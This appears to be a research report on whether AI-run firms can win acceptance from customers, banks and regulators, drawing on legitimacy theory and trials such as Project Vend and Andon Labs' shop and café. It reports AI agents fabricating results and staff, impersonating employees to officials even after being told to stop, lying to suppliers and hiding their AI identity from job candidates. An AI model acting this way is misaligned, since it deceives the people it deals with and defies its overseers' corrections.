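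*Algorithmic Isomorphism* (Galang, Nylund and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic isomorphism as a process in which deep learning algorithms, rather than human agency, determine organizational forms. On this broader view, AI would shape the structure of the whole organization and not just its scheduling. The working paper is theoretical, so the scheduling interviews remain the more direct evidence, though for a much smaller effect.

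Shared models could also strengthen the older mechanisms. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that if organizations draft their documents with the same few models, the texts will be similar before any regulator or profession presses for it. Such convergence can reverse once people notice it. "Delve" became much rarer in scientific abstracts after it came to be seen as typical of ChatGPT. A model can also supply the right official wording to anyone, which makes that wording a weaker sign of a well-run organization.

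Firms that share a model may still differ a good deal. In the experiment in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of interaction changed what a group of agents did together, even though the agents and their preferences stayed the same. Such rules determine who speaks to whom, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision. If most owners keep the default rules, vendors of agent platforms will influence the form of AI-run firms more than model developers will, and nothing in this process favours forms that a regulator could understand.

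### Looking like a company and being governable like one

HurumoAI had an organization chart that any bank officer could read, but the chart did not reliably show what was happening in the company. Ratliff estimates that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was made up, and he had to check their work to find out which parts. Questioning them again would not have helped much, because the agents kept invented events in memory and later recalled them as true. An inspector who interviewed the chief technology officer about the 40 percent improvement might have heard the same false account each time.

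A human firm's organisation chart is useful to a regulator because the department heads it lists usually remember what happened, have authority over the people who did it, and can lose their jobs or licences for lying about it. Liu similarly argues that hierarchy works among people partly because they have employment contracts and can be held responsible, and that copying the structure gives agents neither contracts nor responsibility.

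Conversely, a firm that looks nothing like a human company could be easier to inspect. Software can log every instruction, handoff and payment in more detail than researchers can usually get from a human organization. An investigator might learn more from the complete log of an agent collective with no job titles than from HurumoAI's executives. This would require that the agents could not rewrite the log and that someone could make sense of it.

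Even a perfect log only records what the agents did, and a creditor or a court also needs someone to hold responsible for it. At HurumoAI, that person was Ratliff, the only human founder.

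## Which kinds of acceptance would an AI-run firm find hardest to win?

Customers, banks and courts judge a firm on different grounds, so an AI-run firm could satisfy some of them and not others. Moral acceptance would probably be the hardest to win, because low prices and a familiar name don't give people anyone to hold responsible for harm. But tobacco companies have traded for decades without much moral approval, and an AI-run firm may need acceptance from banks more, since it could hardly trade without an account.

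### The grounds for acceptance

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) names three kinds of legitimacy: pragmatic (the organization serves the interests of the people judging it), moral (it seems right to them) and cognitive (they understand it or take it for granted). A supermarket usually has all three, because shoppers like the prices, neighbours think the owners behave decently, and everyone knows what a supermarket is for.

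Suchman later co-wrote the review by Deephouse and colleagues, which treats compliance with official rules as a fourth kind. The table adapts their summary.

| Kind | Typical judges | How an organization wins it | How it comes under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Customers, suppliers, investors | Performs well enough | Performs badly |
| Moral | The public, campaigners, the media | Shows that it fits social values | Critics say it violates those values |
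| Cognitive | Anyone working out what it is | Fits a category people know | People doubt that it belongs there |
| Regulatory | Regulators, courts, licensing boards | Applies for approval and meets the standard | Fails an inspection |

One achievement can earn several kinds of acceptance at once. Early car makers entered endurance contests, and finishing or winning them showed buyers that the cars worked and made the whole industry more familiar and respectable. AI-run firms could similarly compete in public tests of bookkeeping or customer service. Good results would show that the firms can do the work, but would leave open who pays for their mistakes.

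Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish accepting an organization without thinking from finding it proper after a recent examination, and they regard the second kind of acceptance as less secure. For example, shoppers take an old food company for granted, while government inspectors keep checking it. An AI-run firm that was open about its management would at first have to rely on the less secure kind of acceptance almost everywhere.

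### Cannabis, tobacco and arms

American cannabis companies have state licences and customers. Most large banks still turn them away, according to High Times' *Cannabis Banking Is Still Broken. This Credit Union Built Around It* (2026), a sponsored article. It says only a few hundred banks and credit unions file the reports required to serve the industry.

The main reason is federal law, which has only partly changed. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. Recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I, pending the outcome of a hearing that ended in July. As of late summer, according to National Law Review's *The Vault Is Still Locked* (2026), banks still had no replacement for a 2014 Treasury memo on how to report on cannabis customers, and no law protecting them if they served those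 customers.

In early November, the newsletter headline *Feds grant protections to 900+ cannabis businesses* (Angell, 2026) added that there were "major exceptions". Eight days later, *16 Governors From Across The U.S. Push Congress To Pass Marijuana Banking* (Angell, 2026) reported that the governors were still asking for a law to widen access to banks. The House of Representatives passed versions of such a law seven times between 2019 and 2022, but the Senate never did, according to *The Long and Winding Road* (National Law Review, 2026). Sponsors filed it again in June.

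Most banks still won't serve cannabis companies, despite more than a decade of eager customers, but the industry has survived. Companies have moved large sums and paid staff in cash, and looked for the few institutions willing to serve them. An AI-run firm would cope less well with the same treatment, because software can't physically handle cash.

Specialist banks might serve some of the AI-run firms that other banks turn away. National Law Review's *Cannabis Rescheduling* (2026) predicted that the banks already serving cannabis companies would remain dominant, since they have paid for the necessary staff and systems, and a newcomer may not recover those costs from deposits alone. If AI-run firms also needed special checks, a few banks might offer them accounts at a higher price, which would make unconventional management expensive but still possible.

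Tobacco and arms makers have the opposite problem. Their business is legal and everyone understands it, but many people think it is wrong, and some investors refuse to own their shares. Deephouse and colleagues cite research by Durand and Vergne on companies that responded to such criticism by selling their arms businesses. But selling a business doesn't close it, and the buyer may care less about public opinion. Moral disapproval seems to do the most damage when it leads a government or a bank to act.

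### Price and speed can win customers first

AI-run firms could win pragmatic acceptance quickly if they were cheaper or faster than their rivals. Deephouse and colleagues note that the protest organizations ACT UP and Earth First! gained pragmatic support from particular groups before the media, regulators or courts accepted them.

A better offer doesn't persuade everyone. In another of the review's examples, many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. The review gives no figures to show how much better an offer would have to be to change their minds.

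Employees who buy on behalf of a company have an extra reason for caution. A saying from the 1960s was that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Managers who chose another supplier had to justify it, and a manager who hired an AI-run firm would probably have to do the same if the work went wrong. Consumers and very small businesses answer to nobody for their purchases, so they are likely to be easier to win as customers.

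Large customers can also impose requirements on firms they never deal with. British Columbia decided to limit access to its timber to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards. A government or large company could insist that every supplier, and every supplier's supplier, name a person responsible for its work. An AI-run firm far down the chain would then face the requirement without applying for anything.

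### Fitting a known category

Founders in a new industry have to explain what they are doing before anyone can approve of it, a problem Aldrich and Fiol drew attention to in 1994. In their terms, as Deephouse and colleagues quote them, cognitive legitimation is "the spread of knowledge about a new venture", and sociopolitical legitimation is the process by which officials, opinion leaders and the public come to accept the venture as right. Aldrich and Fiol expected new industries to be slow to form alliances that would help them gain acceptance. Solar energy producers in Ontario later formed theirs quickly, so the delay isn't inevitable.

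Two survey experiments in Germany, with 663 and 1,203 participants, suggest how much categories matter (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026, *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*). One described an organization running a public consultation, and the other a centre for COVID-19 tests and vaccinations. The descriptions varied in whether the organization was public or private, whether authorities supported or criticized it, and how much support it had from peers.

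The best predictor of approval was whether participants thought the organization was the type that should do the job. Support from peers also helped. Criticism from authorities outweighed strong peer support, but praise from authorities had no discernible effect. If people judged AI-run firms the same way, a licence would bring them little goodwill, and a regulator's warning could outweigh satisfied customers' support.

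The experiment's results may not apply to AI-run firms, because Thaler and colleagues chose tasks that Germans expect the state to perform and did not ask participants to judge AI. People may have no firm expectations about who should run a business that sells invoicing software. They may also never think about who runs it, because an AI-run firm can register as an ordinary company and describe itself as a software business.

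New ventures commonly borrow a familiar category in this way, and doing so is often honest. It becomes risky when a firm invents the details. *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* warns that organizations that try too hard to look legitimate can look manipulative. Kyle's imaginary Stanford degree might reassure a HurumoAI customer, but a customer who checked it would then have reason to doubt everything else Kyle had said.

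AI-run firms might also become familiar simply by becoming numerous. Population ecologists treat the number of firms in an industry as a sign that people accept that type of firm. According to Deephouse and colleagues, these ecologists have found in many industries that survival rates rise with the number of firms, particularly in an industry's early years. Since agents may make founding a firm very cheap, AI-run firms could become numerous, and so familiar, sooner than earlier kinds of company did. But the number of firms is an indirect measure of acceptance, because a growing market also attracts founders and keeps their firms in business. And people can't get used to AI-run firms if they don't know they are dealing with them.

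It is also much easier for a firm to be understood than to be taken for granted. Most people could grasp "a shop run by software" in a minute. The review describes a six-stage model of change in professional fields, by Greenwood and colleagues, in which cognitive legitimacy comes last, after people have come to see the new arrangement as useful and right. People might therefore understand AI-run firms years before they take them for granted.

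### Who answers when something goes wrong?

People may not think about the morality of an AI-run firm until it harms someone. Then they are likely to ask who is responsible, and a firm with no accountable human has no good answer.

Research on human companies suggests that an AI-run firm would fare badly if it blamed its software. Deephouse and colleagues report a study by Elsbach in which organizations did better when they admitted failings than when they denied responsibility, and better when they appealed to accepted rules and practices than to technical matters. A firm that said "The model made an error that we could not have foreseen" would be both denying responsibility and giving a technical explanation. Lamin and Zaheer, studying companies accused of using sweatshops, found that very defensive replies slowed their recovery with the general public. Investors reacted differently, so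 a firm could keep its funding while losing its reputation with the public.

An apology probably works best when the organization also makes amends. An AI-run firm could pay compensation from its own funds or through an insurer, and an agent could write a fluent apology, but neither would put anyone at risk of losing a job, a licence or their liberty. Some victims would be content with the money, but others would want a person to bear some of the consequences, and a firm with nobody in charge could not offer them that, even if it were well insured.

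But moral acceptance might not require a human manager. In *Negotiating Legitimacy*, Reinecke, Bommel and Spicer describe moral legitimacy as continually negotiated between organizations and audiences with different values, who sometimes settle on a compromise. For an AI-run firm, the compromise could be a human owner who accepts liability for daily decisions without taking part in them.

### Private opinions and what others seem to accept

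A bank officer may see nothing wrong with an AI-run firm and still refuse it an account. Bitektine and Haack explain such behaviour in *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy* by separating two judgments. Propriety is a person's own view of whether an organization is acceptable. Validity is the apparent consensus, which people learn from the majority around them and from the media, the government and the courts. People often go along with a consensus they privately disagree with.

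Cannabis banking appears to work partly like this. According to National Law Review, compliance officers are waiting for someone else to move first. Their expectations about what their regulators will tolerate matter more than their own opinions of cannabis.

Surveys of private opinion could therefore mislead in either direction. Many people might be willing to deal with AI-run firms while banks kept refusing them, or many might dislike such firms but say nothing because everyone else seemed content. Bitektine and Haack give the example of hockey fans who avoid criticizing the local team however badly it plays. *Legitimacy Revisited* likewise distinguishes apparent approval from actual agreement, because people can seem to approve without agreeing.

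Opinion can also shift suddenly when disagreement is hidden. Once a court ruling, a scandal or something similar gives people a reason to speak, they discover how many others share their view. In Tost's model, which Deephouse and colleagues summarize, people mostly accept organizations passively and examine them closely only after a shock. A serious accident at one AI-run firm could make customers and banks re-examine many others, including some that had traded unnoticed for years.

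### Accepted organizations can still do harm

Winning every kind of acceptance would not show that an AI-run firm was good for people. Boersma, in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths*, lists misconduct at some of the world's largest companies, including Enron's false accounts and the devices Volkswagen installed to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen was a household name with satisfied customers, and its cars passed the official tests because of those devices.

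Acceptance can also keep a harmful practice going. *Legitimacy as a social process* describes theories in which everyday judgments about what is legitimate help maintain inequality within organizations and labour markets. An AI-run firm might meet less resistance for treating workers or borrowers unfairly in a familiar way than for using a fair but unfamiliar approach.

Acceptance may even make harm harder to detect. In their review, Deephouse and colleagues point out that legitimate organizations can largely do as they like without anyone questioning them, while those whose legitimacy is disputed have less freedom and face closer monitoring. They add that regulators may give prominent, reputable organizations only a token inspection. If AI-run firms followed the same path, outsiders would watch them most closely while they were new and small, and less closely as they became familiar and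 took on more of the economy.

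## Do customers and trading partners avoid businesses run by AI?

Experiments suggest that a firm can lose trust and sales by telling people that it uses AI. Yet in live trials, people have bought snacks, coffee and candles from AI-run shops without much hesitation, and suppliers have delivered to the shops. These trials are a weak test of whether people avoid AI-run businesses, because a human company backed each shop and the agents' mistakes alone could explain the shops' losses.

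### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a computer's judgment even when it is better than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

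*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. They moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

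The two results are compatible, since Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Customers and trading partners might similarly trust an AI-run firm at first, then stop after seeing it make a mistake.

Aversion is sometimes rational. Amazon tested a system that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, and Dagens PS reports that several managers asked technicians to switch it off because it didn't account for differences between workers. One manager wrote that it could not tell a big, fast worker from an older, smaller one. Amazon says the complaints came from a few managers early in the test.

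### What disclosure costs

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. When the bot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold well when customers weren't told.

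The calls followed a tight script, and the trial took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, so the loss could be smaller now. Customers also learned only that the caller was a machine, so they had no reason to doubt that people ran the company.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a similar loss of trust. In 13 experiments, evaluators had less trust in people who admitted using AI in their work than in people who said nothing about it. The effect was weaker, but still present, among evaluators with a favourable attitude to technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the lost trust to reduced legitimacy, because evaluators saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job. If this explanation is right, a firm could not fully solve the problem by improving its AI.

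Both studies concern AI in a single role. Someone who dislikes a robotic sales call may not care who sets a café's prices, and someone who enjoys chatting with a bot may still want a person in charge of the company.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI-run shop that began as a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies what goes wrong. Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

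Anthropic's employees used the shop eagerly, and many tried to outwit it. In the first phase, in 2025, they talked Claudius into many discounts and some free goods, according to Anthropic. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it once promised to deliver orders in person.

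In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. It expanded to New York and London because employees there felt left out. But customers could still trick it. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree in advance on the price of a large quantity of onions that an employee would buy in January, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

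Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". The agent acting as chief executive helped little and may have made things worse. So an AI-run firm may adopt some written procedures because they work, even if no regulator or bank requires them, but the experiment doesn't suggest a similar reason to keep a recognizable hierarchy.

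These customers knew they were dealing with an AI and had little at stake. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, mostly at AI companies and similar businesses, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or roughly $28 per user. None of the AI agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs. People who work in AI may enjoy buying a few dollars' worth of snacks from an AI, but people outside the field might still avoid an AI accountant.

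### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then opened an AI-run shop, Andon Market, to the general public in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. It had signed a three-year lease, given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff.

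Early visitors were curious. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes some who came because of the AI and others who learned about it as they walked in. One customer tried unsuccessfully to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out how Luna set its prices.

By September the store had few visitors of any kind. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found no customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. It also quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which a clerk had served two visitors in about an hour. Both took free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

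Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by then, but the shop probably lost more than $40,000. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, which would leave almost nothing for wages, stock and the AI itself. An employee told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years, so the balance may exclude much of the cost.

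Customers had many reasons to stay away other than distrust of AI. Spider's Web describes a shop without price tags, where customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost. A mug was $28 and a handful of pistachios was $14. Scheduling errors once closed the shop for several days. When the SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, the clerk was not allowed to sell it, and Luna replied over the telephone that the shop did not sell lollipops.

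### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café opened in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by an AI agent called Mona. It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post by Andon Labs. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café's fame probably helped it win these two deals. If the total includes them, they made up more than a quarter of it.

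*The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reported in May that many customers were amused to find an AI in charge. One said it was nice to see what happened "if you push the boundary", and that her drink was good. Business Today (2026) claims that most people ordered, sat down and left without knowing that the manager was an AI, although a screen on the wall showed how much money it had left.

In June, that screen showed that 300,000 kronor had shrunk to 18,486, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the money was spent setting up the café, according to Brooks. By November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café's revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

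Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day in spring. The figure is rough and covers people rather than purchases, but the decline looks large enough to suggest that many early visitors came for the novelty. Those who returned may have found little to buy. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter asked for a cinnamon bun in June, Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

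Andon Labs did not open a matching café under a human manager, or one that kept its AI manager secret. Sales were poor, but without such a comparison we can't tell how many people stayed away because of the AI, or how many of the early customers would have come without it.

### Suppliers and employees have more at stake

A café customer risks the price of a coffee, while a wholesaler that delivers before it is paid is lending the café money. A company that buys equipment needs the seller to honour a warranty years later, and someone harmed by a product needs a person or company to sue. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who would be to blame if one of Mona's customers got food poisoning.

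Suppliers still dealt with both agents. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, opened accounts with wholesalers, and got permits for food handling and outdoor seating. In San Francisco, the artist Melissa Ayr negotiated with Luna over which of her works the shop would display and on what terms. Luna also made consignment deals with artists, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name. Artists on consignment usually get paid only after their work sells, so they have to trust the shop.

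The same post includes a complaint about vendors who "ghost" Luna (stop replying). The AI may have put some of them off, but suppliers also ignore small shops run by humans, and an agent's own publicity is poor evidence of why these vendors stopped replying.

These partners were all dealing with a human-run company as well as an AI. Andon Labs had signed both leases and legally employed the staff, so a landlord or an unpaid worker could make a claim against it. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were passing government labour inspections with no human making decisions, but the employer being inspected would still have been a human-run company. The trials suggest that suppliers and officials will deal with an AI manager when a conventional company is responsible for it.

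Partners also have practical reasons to be cautious that have little to do with legitimacy. According to Brooks, an agent running a simulated vending business promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Mona, another agent, missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times. A supplier that demanded payment in advance from either agent might just be responding to that agent's record.

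About 30 people, some with doctorates, answered Mona's advertisement for a barista even though its first line said that an AI was doing the hiring. Luna, by contrast, did not always tell candidates that it was an AI, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It explained to one candidate that it was an AI and had no face only after the candidate remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off.

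The staff's guaranteed pay did not depend on Luna's judgment. When the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans had to tell Luna to look up the attendance policy it had written and forgotten. They then reviewed and carried out its recommendation. People might be much less willing to work for an agent that could stop their wages without human review.

### The incentive to hide AI control

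If disclosure reduces sales, a firm can avoid the loss by not disclosing that AI runs it. Suppose an AI-run firm earns $10,000 a month before fixed costs, and disclosure would reduce that by 20 percent. Hiding the AI is worth $2,000 a month. If discovery would cost the firm $50,000 in fines and lost customers, hiding pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 4 percent a month. If disclosure instead reduced earnings by about 80 percent, a loss as large as the one in the sales-call trial, hiding would pay up to a chance of 16 percent a month.

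The more customers dislike AI control, the stronger a firm's incentive to conceal it. This dislike would push firms toward human management only if customers could find out who was in charge. Otherwise, it would push them to present an AI-run business under human names and photographs, which is much cheaper than employing human managers.

Being exposed can hurt a business even if it isn't fined. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. A business that expects a journalist or former employee to reveal the truth would therefore do better to disclose it first. But a small, little-known online business may reasonably expect that nobody will investigate.

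An AI may conceal its role in a business without its owner deciding that it should. PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same in another colleague's name. Mona thus catered to the preference it expected officials to have without involving a human.

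When Petersson asked one of Andon Labs' vending agents who made sure that prices were fair, it invented a pricing team with a compliance officer and a rule that at least two members must review every change. When he asked for their names, the agent noted in its written reasoning that it had none, then gave him four. This answer would probably have reassured a customer worried about fairness, who could not have checked it.

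A firm can also exaggerate its AI's role. Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and Luna its owner, although Andon Labs signed the lease and put up the money. The publicity brought in curious visitors. If AI control began to deter customers instead of attracting them, the same firm would have reason to claim that humans were in charge, so customers can't rely on what firms volunteer in either case.

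Human-run rivals might solve part of the problem by advertising that people run them, since customers could then suspect any firm that didn't. But someone would have to check the claims, because an AI-run firm could post the same notice. Required disclosure, as in Delaware's draft bill, also depends on checks. It would need to cover who controls the business, because a label on a chatbot shows only who is answering customers' questions.

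Business partners can find out whether a company is run by AI more easily than shoppers can. A large buyer can ask for a named director, visit the office and write penalties for false statements into the contract. A platform can remove AI agents, as LinkedIn did with HurumoAI's Kyle. Shoppers have few such options, so an AI-run business can evade their aversion more easily than a bank's or a wholesaler's.

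### Does aversion fade?

Some evidence suggests that people get used to dealing with AI. In the sales-call trial, disclosure did less damage among customers who had prior experience with AI. Anthropic noticed that its employees gradually stopped trying to trick Claudius, and wrote that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal".

As people become more familiar with an AI, they also have more chances to see it make mistakes, which is what put off Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. At the café, baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The shelf was harmless fun in a café, but customers would be less forgiving of similar errors at an AI-run pharmacy. Whether familiarity helps probably depends on how often the AI fails and how much its failures harm the customer.

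A small amount of human control might also be enough to reassure people. In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were more willing to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them, even if only slightly. Participants made these adjustments themselves, so control by a manager they never met might reassure them less. But if customers reacted similarly to a human with a minor role, an AI-run firm could satisfy them while leaving nearly every decision to its agents.

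Low prices might win over people who remain reluctant, but Andon Labs hasn't tested this at either of its shops. Luna's prices were high even for an affluent part of San Francisco.

Aversion to AI-run businesses could also matter less if companies let AI agents do their buying. An agent told to find the cheapest reliable supplier has no obvious reason to favor one run by a person, although it may have picked up some human preferences from its training text. Its instructions would probably matter more. The agents on Moltbook followed explicit steps and ignored softer guidance. A purchasing agent that behaved the same way would apply a rule such as "buy only from firms with a named, insured director" to every order, even when a human buyer might waive it for a good price. Without such a rule, an agent might never check who runs the supplier.

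## When does a cost advantage outweigh the penalty for being unconventional?

An AI-run firm can benefit financially from being unconventional if it saves more by doing without managers than it loses through refused sales, more expensive financing and extra compliance. Colleges, companies, hospitals and law firms have all broken the conventions of their fields under economic pressure, and the colleges often benefited. However, people still ran all of these organizations, and no saving can make up for a refusal that cuts off a firm's entire income.

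### Colleges that taught job skills

American liberal arts colleges traditionally taught subjects such as history and philosophy, and people in the field looked down on training students for particular jobs. In *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, Kraatz and Zajac (1996) followed 631 such private colleges from 1971 to 1986, while students' preferences were changing. DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests the colleges would resist change, copy their most prestigious rivals and grow more alike.

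Most of this did not happen. Many colleges made their courses more professional or vocational, and they generally didn't imitate the most prestigious colleges. As a group, they became less alike over time. Students' changing preferences and differences in local economies and populations strongly predicted the changes. Breaking the norm didn't hurt enrolment or survival, and often helped.

The colleges chose whether to change, and those that expected to gain were presumably the most likely to do so, so a college picked at random might have gained less. The new courses also left most of the institution as it was. A college that taught accounting still had a president, professors and a campus, and could still teach philosophy. The equivalent for a company would be to give its managers AI agents, which breaks with convention much less than removing the managers.

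### Safety in numbers in Japan

In the decades after the Second World War, large Japanese companies gave their regular male employees an unwritten promise of a job from graduation until retirement. When the economy stagnated in the 1990s, many managers decided they had too many employees. But a company that broke the promise risked its reputation with recruits, customers and the press.

In 1993, the electronics maker Pioneer told 35 senior employees to retire or be dismissed. The media treated the announcement as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer withdrew it after several weeks. A few years later, similar announcements by other companies drew no comment. Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Safety in Numbers*, argue that each company that cut jobs made it safer for the next to do so, because critics can easily single out one company but not hundreds.

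An earlier draft, *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, followed 1,638 listed companies from 1990 to 1997. It counted a company as downsizing in any year when its workforce shrank by at least 5 percent, whether through layoffs, early retirement, transfers to affiliated companies or reduced hiring. The share of companies downsizing rose from 3.8 percent in 1991 to 24.0 percent in 1996.

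Weak profits and falling sales made companies more likely to cut jobs. At first, large companies held back more than small ones, even after Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for the possibility that large companies could afford to wait through more bad years. The difference shrank as more companies cut jobs. For a company with an average record of losses, their estimates imply that size stopped restraining cuts once about one company in seven was downsizing each year, as happened in Japan around 1996.

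For deeper cuts, of 10 percent or more, the evidence of safety in numbers was clear only among companies that graduates ranked highly as employers. Ahmadjian and Robinson suggest that cuts of this size were still rare enough to stand out. By the same reasoning, companies that replace some of their managers with agents may soon attract little notice, while a company with no managers would stand out for much longer.

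Some other change during the 1990s could also have encouraged companies to cut jobs, although the pattern held after Ahmadjian and Robinson controlled for economic growth and the passage of time. They also checked whether job cuts had become respectable. If so, healthy companies should have started making them too, as healthy companies had in the United States, but cuts in Japan remained closely tied to poor results. Companies seem to have had less to fear from critics, even though the critics hadn't changed their minds. AI-run firms could likewise multiply before most people approved of them.

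*Race to the Bottom?* argues that the old convention of lifetime employment was still intact among large Japanese companies, which kept core workers on the payroll even when earnings stagnated or fell. Both accounts can be right, because a company can shrink by 5% without dismissing any core workers. An AI-run firm might similarly cut nearly all its staff but keep the one or two people a bank or regulator expects it to have.

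### Who breaks with convention first?

In Japan, companies that were older, paid high wages or had a strong reputation among graduates had the most to lose from cutting jobs, and they waited longest to do it. Companies with more foreign shareholders cut jobs sooner. Ahmadjian and Robinson explain that these shareholders were mostly American and European institutions that cared less about permanent employment, and that American investment banks praised companies for announcing cuts. An AI-run startup funded by technology investors may be in a similar position, since those investors might admire an unconventional form that a local bank would distrust.

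Reputation can also make it easier to depart from convention, as it did among large law firms. Prestigious American firms typically hired graduates straight from law school and, after several years, either made them partners or let them go. *Institutional change in large law firms* (Sherer and Lee, 2002) examined when more than 200 principal offices of large firms departed from standard employment practices. Offices that were short of lawyers adopted new practices to find them elsewhere. Sherer and Lee conclude that scarcity drives such changes and legitimacy enables them.

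A good reputation may have discouraged Japanese companies from cutting jobs because the cuts looked like a broken promise, whereas a law firm that hired differently was not obviously betraying anyone. Which pattern AI-run firms follow may therefore depend on how the public sees them. If handing a business to agents looks like ordinary modernization, well-known companies could do it first and make it respectable. If it looks like a way to dismiss workers or escape blame, obscure firms would probably go first.

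Copying can also spread a departure from convention. D'aunno, Succi and Alexander (2000), in *The Role of Institutional and Market Forces in Divergent Organizational Change*, studied which rural hospitals in the United States changed their core activities in unconventional ways, using data on all such hospitals from 1984 to 1991. Market forces, including nearby competitors and a weak mix of services, made a difference. So did state regulation, norms of ownership and governance, and the example of hospitals that had already changed. One successful AI-run firm could likewise attract many imitators.

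### How different can a firm afford to be?

A firm can conform in some ways and differ in others. Deephouse (1999), in *To be different, or to be the same?*, points out that a firm that differs from its rivals faces less competition, while one that resembles them can more easily show that it is legitimate. Since both improve performance, he expected firms to do best at a moderate level of similarity, and data on commercial banks over several years supported this. He advised firms to be "as different as legitimately possible".

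Deephouse again compared firms' strategies, not how they were managed. The best balance for an AI-run firm might be to have unusually low costs but look very ordinary.

*To be different or to be the same*, a later paper on small firms, reports that they benefit from resembling their peers only when they compete in the same markets. So a tiny AI-run business in its own niche may gain little by looking like other companies.

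### The trade-off as an inequality

Suppose a conventional firm sells something at price *p* and spends *c* to provide each unit, so that it earns *p* − *c*. An AI-run rival saves *s* per unit but pays an extra *k* for finance and compliance, such as higher interest, insurance premiums and legal fees. It also loses a share *r* of its sales because some people refuse to deal with it. If its costs stay the same when customers stay away, it earns (1 − *r*)*p* − (*c* − *s* + *k*) for each unit that the conventional firm sells. It therefore does better than the conventional firm, and can be expected to grow at its expense, when

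*s* > *rp* + *k*

The saving must exceed the revenue lost to refusals plus the extra cost of finance and compliance. This formula somewhat overstates the penalty for firms whose costs fall when they sell less.

The table applies it to two imaginary businesses. The software seller saves a large part of its price because agents can do most of the work. The clinic still needs doctors and nurses, so it saves only on administration. It also loses more patients, because one insurer's refusal can keep away everyone the insurer covers.

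| | Software subscription, per month | Clinic visit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | $150 |
| Saving from AI management | $20 | $20 |
| Revenue lost to refusals | $5 (10% refuse) | $45 (30% refuse) |
| Extra finance and compliance | $2 | $15 |
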